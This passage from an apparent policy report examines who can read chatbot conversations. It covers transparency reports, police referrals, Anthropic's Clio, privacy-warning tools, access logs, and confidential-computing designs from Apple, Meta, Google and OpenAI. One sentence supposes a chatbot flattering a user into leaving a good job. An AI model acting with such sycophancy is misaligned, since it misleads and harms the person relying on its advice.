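OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 content requests in the latest six-month period, about eleven times as many as in the second half of 2024. ChatGPT also gained users over that time, so investigators haven't necessarily become more interested in each user. The number is still very small for a service with more than 900 million users.

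The six-monthly reports also show how often the companies hand over data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received and for seven of the 20 non-content requests. A low share could mean that a company resisted weak requests or that it had no matching data, and the totals don't show which.

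Some entries give almost no information. For secret US national security demands in 2024, Anthropic reports only the range "0-99", so readers can't tell whether it received none or 99.

The reports also leave out private lawsuits, so OpenAI's figures don't include the 20 million de-identified conversations that a court ordered it to give lawyers for The New York Times and other publishers. They don't cover cases in which a provider contacts the police on its own initiative either, because no government asked for the data.

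Google's figures are much larger but less informative about chatbots. According to Google's *Global requests for user information*, governments made 236,520 requests covering 510,794 accounts in the first half of 2024, and Google disclosed at least some information in 82% of cases. These totals cover the whole company and don't separate Gemini from services such as Gmail and YouTube, so a Gemini user can't learn how often investigators obtain Gemini conversations.

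A newer kind of request, the reverse search, could also expose many people while adding little or nothing to Google's account total. In a reverse search, investigators start with something a person did and ask the company who did it. For example, US agents seeking the administrator of child abuse websites asked a chatbot provider who had entered a particular prompt. Such searches could be undercounted because, according to Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs*, the total excludes some accounts that a request doesn't name but describes by other criteria.

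*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion of this problem at the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups. Participants thought the child abuse request was properly limited, but worried that governments could use the same technique without safeguards. They also pointed out that a government can obtain only what a company has kept and can link to a user. A provider may therefore protect users more by deleting logs early than by being willing to contest requests. The organisation plans to publish a report on access to generative AI data through legal processes, which would give outsiders a source other than the providers.

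Outsiders can currently check only some of the figures, such as when a court unseals a warrant or a journalist obtains police records. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires further reports, but they are easy to misread. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* reports no orders from member states under the act during 2025. European police may still have asked for data, since OpenAI refers readers to separate reports for government data requests. The company also lists warnings to users under the heading for suspensions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude's website and app that fall within the act.

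### Bans and reports to the authorities

Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to nearly 11% of the appeals, up from about 3% in the previous six months. These totals can't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes, became more willing to correct them, or received more appeals with merit.

The number of bans can't be used to work out how many conversations people read. Software can contribute to a ban without a person opening the conversation log, particularly when the user has broken the rule about which countries can use Claude. A reviewer can also read a conversation and take no action, so it isn't counted among the bans.

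Child sexual abuse accounts for by far the largest published number of reports to authorities. American companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them on to the police. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 126,597 and Anthropic sent 15,079. Anthropic attributes 12,614 of its reports to hash-matching and 2,018 to software that recognises previously unknown material. Several reports can concern the same person, so these figures are not the number of users reported.

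OpenAI gave much less detail about its referrals over possible violence, which numbered more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo points out that it didn't say how many led to arrests, which countries received them or how the total compared with earlier quarters, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI has lowered its threshold for referrals or found more dangerous users.

OpenAI may give more information in a Community Safety Report, which it promises to publish every six months from early 2027. The first will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and data on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or how many were mistaken. A count of people whom police investigated and cleared would be especially useful, though OpenAI would need the police to share the outcomes.

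Anthropic doesn't appear to publish a comparable total. The public learned that it had filed at least nine police reports over threats to its staff and offices because a local news outlet obtained the records. Public records requests can reveal referrals that a company doesn't publish, but a journalist has to know which police force to ask.

### Figures that are still missing

None of the three companies appears to publish how many conversations people read or how many contractors can access them. The best evidence comes from journalism. Leaked documents showed that hundreds of contractors worked on Project Lily, and the Pulitzer Center described the group reading flagged conversations at OpenAI as tiny.

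OpenAI could probably produce such figures easily, because it says it monitors and logs all access to user content. It could report how many conversations its staff and service providers opened for each of the four reasons on its help page. It could also publish the share of conversations it selects for improvement review. Users could then estimate the chance that one of their conversations had been read, at least if OpenAI selected conversations at random.

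If OpenAI worried that exact numbers would help competitors, a range would still be useful. Users would learn a lot from knowing whether contractors read thousands or millions of conversations a month.

AI companies seem to be becoming less open in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an outside comparison, scores developers out of 100 on the information they make public. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Most of the large American developers scored in the middle.

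The researchers changed the indicators and added companies between editions, so some of the fall may come from a harder test and a different mix of companies. The indicators now cover whether developers disclose which usage data they train on and how they notify users. But the total score also covers topics such as computing power, so a company could score well overall while saying little about who opens chat logs. The index also measures what companies disclose rather than how they behave, so a company that openly kept every conversation forever could outscore one that deleted them overnight without explaining how.

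### How Clio studies conversations without showing them to analysts

Companies have legitimate reasons to want to know what people use their chatbots for. Anthropic's Clio system shows analysts descriptions of large groups of conversations instead of having them read a sample (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

Suppose a man asks Claude how to persuade his mother, who has dementia, to take her tablets. Clio would handle the conversation in several steps:

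1. A model writes a short summary, with instructions to leave out private details. It might write "advice on giving medicine to a relative with dementia".
2. Another program turns the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with summaries whose numbers are similar.
3. A model gives each group a title and description, again with instructions to omit anything private.
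4. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
5. A final model audits the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify someone.

The analyst then sees what share of conversations concern dementia care, but not what the man typed. Each layer is meant to catch errors the others miss. If the first model leaves the mother's name in its summary, the name is unlikely to appear in the description of the whole group, and the audit may catch it if it does.

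The researchers tested whether the groups were accurate by creating nearly 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. The researchers also used Clio on a million real conversations with Claude, far more than a team could have read.

Clio can replace human reading when the aim is to learn about general patterns. Contractors who judge whether a reply was kind or accurate still have to read it, because that depends on the exact words, and safety reviewers need the conversation itself before they decide whether to ban or report someone. Anthropic also uses Clio in safety investigations, where it can help staff decide where to look. Only a small number of authorised staff can see those results.

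The minimum group size offers limited protection because an attacker could meet it with fake accounts. Suppose the minimum were a hypothetical 100 accounts. Someone who wanted to learn about a particular user could open 99 and fill them with conversations resembling that user's unusual situation. The group would then meet the minimum with only one real person in it. The attacker would still need to see the results, and the group's description would have to include something new about the victim and get past the audit.

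Differential privacy, a mathematical approach, offers a guarantee that Clio doesn't. It adds randomness to an analysis so that no one person's data can change the result much. For any possible result:

chance with her data ≤ e^ε × chance without her data

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, including one person's conversations could make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. But the added randomness makes results less accurate, especially for small groups.

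Outsiders can rebuild much of Clio from the instructions in the paper and try it on public conversations, but they can't confirm that Anthropic runs the same version, keeps to the thresholds or stops analysts from opening the original logs. People can still read those logs by other routes that Clio doesn't affect. OpenAI publishes similar research, such as *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), from what it describes as aggregated data, and readers have to trust the company in much the same way.

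### Tools that warn users before or after they share

Some researchers have tried to reduce what reaches the provider or another reader by pointing out personal details to the person who typed them. Three papers from 2026 tested this idea, using designs that differ greatly in the strength of evidence they can provide.

In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) ran the largest experiment. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a topic some might find embarrassing. The researchers divided them into three groups. The first group's answers went straight to the researchers. The second group could edit the transcript freely after the interview. The third could do the same, but a model also highlighted personal details and suggested changes, such as replacing a name with a placeholder or "18 years old" with "young adult". Both editing groups knew before the interview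 that they could edit the transcript.

The suggestions significantly reduced identifying information, and the answers remained about as relevant and clear. People mostly made small replacements rather than deleting whole passages. Free editing worked less well, and some participants added detail that revealed something new. People evidently needed help noticing what could identify them, as well as a chance to reconsider.

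The groups reported a similar sense of control over their privacy and similar confidence about disclosing, even though some people had no way to edit their answers and others had an effective tool.

The tool looks better in a research interview than it would in ordinary chatbot use, because the researchers received the transcript only after the participant had edited it. OpenAI has to receive a message before ChatGPT can reply, so editing at the end of a conversation would be too late to keep the details from the company. Editing could still keep them from contractors if OpenAI passed on only the edited version.

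A second tool worked earlier, before the message left the user's computer. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built an imitation of ChatGPT with a privacy panel. When someone pressed send, software in the browser looked for six kinds of detail, including names, addresses and social security numbers, and the panel listed what it found. Users could replace each item with a label, a vaguer description or a fake, or send the message unchanged. They could also open the settings for training and memory from the panel.

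Ten computer science students used the imitation in two one-hour sessions, first without the panel and then with it. They wrote emails, summarised text and searched long documents that contained invented personal details. The researchers asked them to treat the information as real, but didn't tell them the study was about privacy.

Without the panel, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern about privacy. With it, they noticed more sensitive information and did more to protect it. The researchers had made the panel ignore health and financial details to see whether students would protect information it didn't flag, and some tried to do so manually. The shortcut also made students more aware of the training opt-out and more likely to use it.

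The study is better evidence of how people reason than of how much the panel helps. The students always used the panel second, so they may have been more careful partly because they had already done similar tasks. The researchers swapped the two sets of tasks between sessions, so an easier set can't explain the result, but practice still could. A researcher also ran each session over a video call while the student shared their screen, and people may protect information more when someone is watching.

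The panel also worked under ideal conditions, because the researchers had designed it to recognise all six kinds of detail wherever they appeared in their own materials. Detecting such details in real messages would be much harder, as OpenAI's tests of Privacy Filter suggest. A user who sees a warning about a phone number may assume that the tool has found everything, even if a note says otherwise.

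*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) looked for longer-lasting changes in what appear to be the same ten students. At least a week before the sessions and again at least a week afterwards, the students explained what information they considered sensitive, how important it was to protect it and how they could do so. Because of the delay, the later answers can show what students remember once the panel is gone. The study had no comparison group, though, so any learning could have come from the surveys and tasks rather than the panel.

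Neither study of the panel was designed to measure trust in OpenAI. All three papers report tests of prototypes under research conditions, and people who see the same warning every day may start dismissing it. A fair trial on a real service would have to run for months and count the personal details that users still sent.

### Access logs and notices of escalation

In-chat tools help before someone else reads a conversation. Christakis also recommends that, where feasible, providers notify users when a conversation goes to a reviewer, or let them see a log of the categories of access to their data. He wants providers to describe which teams and vendors see conversations in readable form and which receive only redacted or derived data.

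An access log for Tom, the invented ChatGPT user who opted out of training on October 1, might look like this:

| Date | Who had access | Reason | What they could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 | Service provider | Model improvement | A conversation without his username, plus a summary of his memories |
| September 20 | OpenAI safety staff | Automated flag, dismissed | A conversation and his account details |
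| November 3 | OpenAI support staff | His own request for help | The conversation he asked about |

Tom would learn from the first entry that a contractor might have seen more than one conversation. If another entry for model improvement appeared after October 1, he could ask why his opt-out hadn't worked. He couldn't get either piece of information from a general notice.

According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), which covers users worldwide, the company received 1,633,986 requests for access to personal data in 2024. It completed all but 534 at least in part, in less than 72 hours on average. Adding a record of human access would be a different technical task, but OpenAI can evidently already send users their data on this scale.

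De-identification makes it harder to tell Tom that a contractor opened his conversation. OpenAI would need to know that the conversation was his, which could mean keeping the link to his account that de-identification is supposed to remove. It could avoid this by writing the log entry when it selects the conversation, before separating it from the account. Tom would then know that the conversation had gone to the contractors but not whether anyone had opened it.

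Telling users immediately that staff had read their chats in a safety review could alert someone planning an attack, who might then destroy evidence or act sooner. A provider could delay the notice, as OpenAI already does with some government requests. The case for telling people is stronger when a reviewer has dismissed the flag, because there is no investigation left to protect. Even then, a new mother who had described unwanted thoughts of harming her baby might be horrified to learn that a stranger had read them. Providers could let users choose whether to receive such notices.

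The log would also depend on the provider's honesty. Tom could notice a suspicious entry, but he couldn't tell whether one was missing. An independent auditor could compare the logs that users see with the provider's internal records, and create test accounts to check that human access produces an entry. Even an auditor would struggle to find access that bypassed the internal records.

### Whether openness raises or lowers trust

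Providers have reason to hesitate over such measures, since openness can make people angry. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed without being asked that it referred some users to the police, and many online commenters were furious. In the experiment with a virtual interviewer, people who believed that a person was watching were more afraid of being judged. A prominent warning about contractors could have a similar effect, and the first company to display one might lose users to a competitor that also used contractors but didn't display a warning as prominently.

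The ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues found sharing less acceptable when nobody had told the person in the scenario about it, but they didn't approve of disclosed sharing either. The experiment measured reactions to hypothetical sharing, so it can't show how many customers a real company would lose by being candid.

The effect of disclosure may depend on who makes it. A provider that explains human review before the first conversation gives users a choice, while one that waits for a leak has to explain the practice and why it didn't tell users earlier. This argument for early disclosure is plausible, but it needs to be tested in an experiment that presents the same practice both as disclosed by the provider and as revealed by a leak.

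Conversely, openness could make people trust a provider more without making them safer. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that people who felt more in control of how their information was released were more willing to reveal sensitive things. This could leave them more exposed, because control over release doesn't determine who later gets access or what they do with the information. A chatbot user might likewise confide more after seeing a detailed settings page or an empty access log, even though the company had changed nothing about who could read the conversation.

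Li and colleagues found a different mismatch, in which AI suggestions improved protection but left people's sense of control about the same. A company that judged its privacy tools by how much control users said they felt could therefore drop one that worked. It might also have little commercial reason to build a good one if customers couldn't notice the difference.

Christakis argues that uncertainty about confidentiality already does harm, because some people censor themselves and others reveal too much under false assumptions. He accepts that his recommendations need testing. Trust alone would be a poor measure of success, because someone who wrongly believes that medical privacy law covers ChatGPT ought to trust it less after learning that it doesn't. Researchers could instead ask users who they think can read their conversations, compare the answers with the provider's practice, and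 see whether people who object to a human reader type less or change their settings. Nobody appears to have tested an access log or a notice of escalation this way on a working consumer chatbot.

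## Designs that keep the provider from reading conversations

An access log records that someone has opened a conversation but doesn't prevent them from doing so. Since 2024 several technology companies have started running AI models on servers designed to keep their own staff from looking in. Christakis describes this as a move from promise-based to constraint-based privacy. A company can break a promise not to look, or rewrite it in the next policy update. Under a technical constraint, it would have to alter its software or hardware before it could read anything, and in a good design outsiders could notice the change.

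Some privacy features hide conversations from other people who use the same device, but not from the provider. In October 2026 OpenAI let ChatGPT users lock chosen conversations behind a PIN, which removes them from the visible history and from search. *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) reports that the lock does not change how OpenAI stores the conversations or uses them for training.

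### Where the text is readable

If the model runs on the user's own phone or laptop, the provider never receives the messages, so it has nothing to show a contractor or hand to a court. But the strongest models need far more memory and computing power than a phone has. Apple, Google and Meta built private server systems for tasks too demanding for the device.

A provider can instead keep the model on its servers and encrypt the saved history with a key that only the user holds. A hacker who stole the history would get scrambled text, and so would a court that ordered the provider to produce it. However, the server still needs the unencrypted text of each new message to answer it, and of the earlier messages when the user continues an old conversation. A user who loses the key also loses the history. During its dispute with The New York Times over chat logs, OpenAI said its long-term plans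 included encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device, with automated checks for safety problems.

Confidential computing protects the text while the model is answering. The model runs on the provider's server in a hardware-protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to shut out the server's operating system and administrators.

| Design | When the text is readable outside the user's device | Who could read it |
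|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | For as long as the provider keeps it | Staff, contractors and anyone who obtains the log |
| Model on the device | Never | Nobody, unless the device itself sends out a copy |
| Saved history under the user's key | While the model is answering | The provider, if its software copies the text at that moment |
| Confidential computing | While the model is answering, inside protected hardware | Someone who defeats the hardware or gets altered software accepted |

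None of the four designs stops a browser extension from copying the conversation off the user's screen.

### One request to Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers. The system handles tasks that are too demanding for the device, which might include summarising a woman's long exchange of emails about her brother's drinking.

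1. Apple has already published the software that its servers run and added the software's fingerprint to a public log. The fingerprint is a long number calculated from the software, and changing a single line would change it. Apple can add entries to the log but can't alter old ones without detection.
2. The phone asks for an attestation, a signed statement of what software the server is running. The server's hardware measures the software and signs the result with a key that outsiders can't copy.
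3. The phone checks the statement. It sends data only if the signature is genuine *and* the fingerprint is in the public log.
4. The phone encrypts the emails so that only the approved server can decrypt them. Other machines that pass the request along see scrambled data.
5. The server decrypts the emails, the model writes the summary, and the server returns it in encrypted form.
6. The server discards the emails and the summary.

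Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that a user's data be available to no one else, "not even to Apple staff, not even during active processing". It also bans keeping the data, including in logs and debugging records. According to a passage quoted by Gruber (2024), Apple left out the tools that engineers normally use to log into a running server and inspect it. This makes faults harder to investigate, but it also leaves no ready-made way into the server for an employee with a grudge or a government order.

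Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. Apple could publish a version that secretly copied emails, and phones would accept it because its fingerprint would be in the log. The protection comes from Apple having to publish the software, but someone still has to examine it. Willison (2024) considered this verifiable transparency, along with the technical enforcement behind it, the most impressive part of the design. AppleInsider reported that Apple opened some of the source code to researchers and offered rewards starting at $50,000 for serious flaws.

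In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding tasks would run on Google's servers, with Nvidia and Intel chips, using models that Apple had built with technology from Google's Gemini. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. It also keeps a public ledger of the machines and requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak data. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so early users may not have had all of them.

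### Meta's sealed chatbot

Meta's system, Private Processing, began in 2025 by summarizing WhatsApp messages and helping users write them. Questions to Meta AI in WhatsApp still reached Meta in readable form, even though Meta can't read users' messages to friends. On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which processes conversations with Meta AI inside the protected hardware. It planned to release the feature in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app over the following months.

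Users of Meta's Incognito Chat can't upload images, and the conversation disappears when they leave it. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) contrasts Incognito Chat with ChatGPT's temporary chats, which OpenAI receives in readable form. A court could order OpenAI to hand over a temporary chat while a copy exists, whereas Meta should have nothing to hand over.

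Meta also tries to avoid knowing who sent a request. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 20, 2026), requests pass through a relay run by another firm, currently Fastly. The relay receives the user's internet address but can't read the message, which it forwards in encrypted form to Meta's gateway without the address. Anonymous credentials show that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the account.

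This makes it hard to spy on a chosen person, because an attacker who controlled one server couldn't direct that person's conversation to it. Heavy users would still face some risk. If the attacker controlled one server in 1,000 (an invented figure) and Meta assigned conversations at random, someone with 1,000 conversations would have a 63% chance of at least one reaching that server, by the earlier formula for contractors. The attacker would get the text without a name, but might still identify the family from a story about a brother's drinking.

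The security firm Trail of Bits examined the system before Meta announced Incognito Chat. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the firm found 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy guarantees. In one, malicious software on the host machine could have supplied false information about the hardware and then read the protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before launch, according to Christakis and Swire. The audit shows that outside scrutiny can catch serious flaws, but also that a company can sincerely but wrongly believe that nobody can read the messages.

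A second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days reviewing the message-summary service. The firm read the source code and confirmed that the service doesn't keep messages. It also warned that users would lose their anonymity if Meta and the relay company worked together.

Meta acknowledges some limits in the hardware. AMD, which makes the processors, doesn't promise to stop certain side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how a program uses shared memory. Some tasks need several Nvidia graphics chips, and in the Hopper generation the link between those chips is unencrypted. Meta relies partly on the link being very fast and on nobody selling equipment that can tap it, which is reasonable protection against a burglar but weaker protection against an intelligence agency that can build the equipment itself.

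### Google, smaller services and the large chatbots

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It uses the same broad approach with Google's own AI chips, and the company removed remote login from them, according to The Hacker News (2025). NCC Group reviewed selected parts of the system and found that an attacker might, under certain conditions, use timing to identify which user sent a request. Google considered the risk low because the system handles so many people's requests at once. A commenter on the forum Hacker News objected that the chip's manufacturer holds the keys on which attestation depends and could share them willingly or under legal pressure (InfoQ, 2025).

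Several small companies sell confidential computing to the public. Phala's *Private Inference* lists its own service alongside Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Privatemode and others. These services mostly run models that their developers have released for anyone to use, such as GLM 5.3. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, by contrast, passes readable text to the company behind the model.

| System | Who can use it | What it covers |
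|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Users of Apple Intelligence | Tasks too demanding for the device |
| Private Processing | WhatsApp and Meta AI users, as Meta extends it | Message summaries, writing help and Incognito Chat |
| Private AI Compute | Owners of Google's Pixel phones | At launch, suggestions from Magic Cue and summaries in Recorder |
| Phala and similar services | Mainly developers | Freely available models |
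| OpenAI's Private Inference | A small group of business customers | OpenAI's most capable models |

These systems still don't appear to cover consumer conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, including questions about medical symptoms. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing Private Inference on November 25, 2026, and hadn't published a price. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as confidential computing for companies with sensitive data. A bank, for example, may soon be able to use OpenAI's models without OpenAI reading its prompts.

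### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes that chatbots offer consumers something similar for sensitive subjects. He calls it Sealed Mode and suggests starting with a clearly labelled entrance such as "Health & Wellbeing – Sealed". Inside it, the provider would:

- stop using conversations for training
- show no ads and use nothing from the conversation to choose ads elsewhere
- stop picking conversations at random for quality review
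- keep only a short security record and delete the rest quickly
- keep personalisation separate from the ordinary chatbot

With the user's permission, Sealed Mode could keep a health profile between conversations, with details such as medications and allergies, which the user could view and delete. Someone who takes warfarin would not have to mention it every time they asked about a painkiller. Temporary chats can't offer this because they are designed to be disposable.

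Christakis wants providers to back these rules with encryption and, where feasible, confidential computing. He leaves open who would check that providers comply. A company could declare its own compliance, which would be quick but hard to verify. Standards bodies or regulators could certify the mode instead, though certification might lag behind changes to the product.

Christakis and Swire later compared Incognito Chat with the Sealed Mode proposal and found that it largely fits. Incognito Chat is stricter on personalisation, since Meta keeps none between conversations. Meta's documents don't explicitly address advertising, but Christakis and Swire infer that Meta can't use conversations for it because it can't read them. Christakis was assessing the product against his own proposal, but the main difference is clear enough from the designs. Sealed Mode allows exceptional human review when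 a conversation triggers a severe warning, while Incognito Chat is designed so that Meta staff see a message only if the user reports it.

### Safety checks nobody outside can see

The most serious objection to chats the provider can't read is that nobody at the company can notice a user planning a murder. Meta responds by running its safety software inside the protected hardware. It has trained its models to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers check the user's messages and the replies. If someone asks how to build a bomb, the software can refuse without Meta learning of the request. It can also direct a suicidal user to a crisis line.

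These checks change the consequences of a mistake. In the earlier invented example, a detector wrongly flagged about 100,000 harmless conversations to catch 99 real threats. Inside a sealed system, the crime novelist would get an irritating refusal, but no stranger would read her draft. The 99 dangerous users would also get only a refusal, and nobody would warn their victims.

The checks may also miss people who spread a harmful plan over many conversations. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026), Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it isn't enough. It had introduced 30-day retention for its Fable 5 model for this reason. A system that keeps no record of conversations and can't identify users has no obvious way to connect related questions asked on different days. It may also have difficulty continuing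 to block a user who repeatedly tries to get around its rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a compromise for businesses. Under Anthropic's plan, a business can store its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans the conversations over time and sends warnings to the business, and Anthropic's staff don't have to review the conversations.

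OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a warning. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the system in August as a challenge to Anthropic's retention rule. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

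In both systems, software written by the AI company has to decrypt the text to scan it, so the text is not strictly unreadable. Employees may not gain much privacy either, because their employer's security team reads the conversations instead.

The arrangement is also hard to apply to consumers. A bank can investigate a warning about one of its traders, but if a man at home tells a chatbot that he will shoot his ex-girlfriend, the warning would go to him, because he is the customer, and would protect nobody.

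A consumer system could release a conversation to human reviewers only when the software inside it detected an extreme risk. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues more generally in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards. Attestation could, for instance, let outsiders confirm that the system was using the published release rule. But the rule would have to be far stricter than the detector in the invented example, or it would open 100,000 harmless conversations that users had been told were sealed.

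Defenders of encryption point out that investigators have many other sources, including location records and phone data. Christakis and Swire apply this argument to chatbots, but it is stronger for investigating crimes than for preventing them. In the Florida case, OpenAI alerted the FBI because of what the man had typed, and investigators can't search the phone records of someone they have no reason to suspect.

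Sealed chats could also protect the company from liability. Lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge and users' suicides depend partly on what the provider knew or should have known. If Meta can't read a conversation, a plaintiff will find it harder to prove that Meta knew about the danger. Christakis and Swire suggest judging such a company on how it designed its safety software, because there would be no decisions about individual users to examine.

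### What else the provider and the user give up

A provider can't train on conversations it doesn't keep. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) noted of Apple's design that a server can answer a question without leaving a trace, but training on personal data means retaining something from it. Meta says it doesn't train on what passes through Private Processing. It could instead train on public, licensed or artificial data, and on conversations that users choose to report.

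User reports are a poor substitute for human review for detecting sycophancy. If a chatbot flatters someone into leaving a good job, that person is unlikely to report the reply, at least until much later. Research with paid volunteers could detect some of the sycophancy that users don't report.

The main drawback for users is that the chatbot doesn't remember earlier conversations. Incognito Chat starts afresh each time, which is inconvenient for someone managing a long illness. Storing the memory on the user's phone might solve this, but the phone would then have to send the relevant parts to the server with each request.

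Connected services create another gap. When Meta AI searches the web, a query has to leave the protected hardware. Meta says it doesn't link the search to the user's identity, and users can turn web search off. But a query that names a rare disease and a village clinic could still reveal a lot about the user.

The cost of these designs is largely unknown. Anthropic doesn't charge businesses for its safeguards, but their cloud provider bills them for storing and moving the data. For a free consumer chatbot, lost revenue may matter more than the cost of hardware. Christakis cites figures showing that OpenAI lost nearly $8 billion in 2025 and that only about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for a subscription. A free user whose conversations the company couldn't read would cost money to serve while providing neither training data nor information for ads. If companies offered this privacy only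 to subscribers, the people least able to pay for a doctor would be left with chatbots whose providers can read their conversations.

### Whether people want it

No study appears to have tested whether consumers understand confidential computing or whether it changes what they tell a chatbot. Demand from businesses is much clearer. Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 customers, many of which found it difficult to use models that required data retention. But large companies have security teams that can compare architectures and regulators that expect them to do so.

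There is little evidence of demand from individual users, and it is weak. On November 11, 2026, Phala displayed traffic of 648,000 tokens a day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That would be about 320 conversations a day if each used 2,000 tokens. The figure covers one small company's sales through one channel, mostly to developers. Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages on May 8, 2026, saying that very few people had turned it on. Some outside observers suspected that the real reason was pressure from the police and child-safety groups. Low use of an optional setting is also weak evidence that users don't care about encryption.

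The names of these features don't help people choose. Claude's Incognito chats aren't used for training, but Anthropic still receives them in readable form. Meta also uses the word "Incognito", but for a chat that it says it can't read, so someone who has used one company's feature could easily misunderstand the other's.

Even users who understand the design have to trust people they can't check. Users rely on the chip manufacturers to guard their signing keys, on the relay company not to share its records with the provider, and on researchers to keep examining each new version of the software. Meta also writes the WhatsApp app that verifies Meta's servers from the user's phone.
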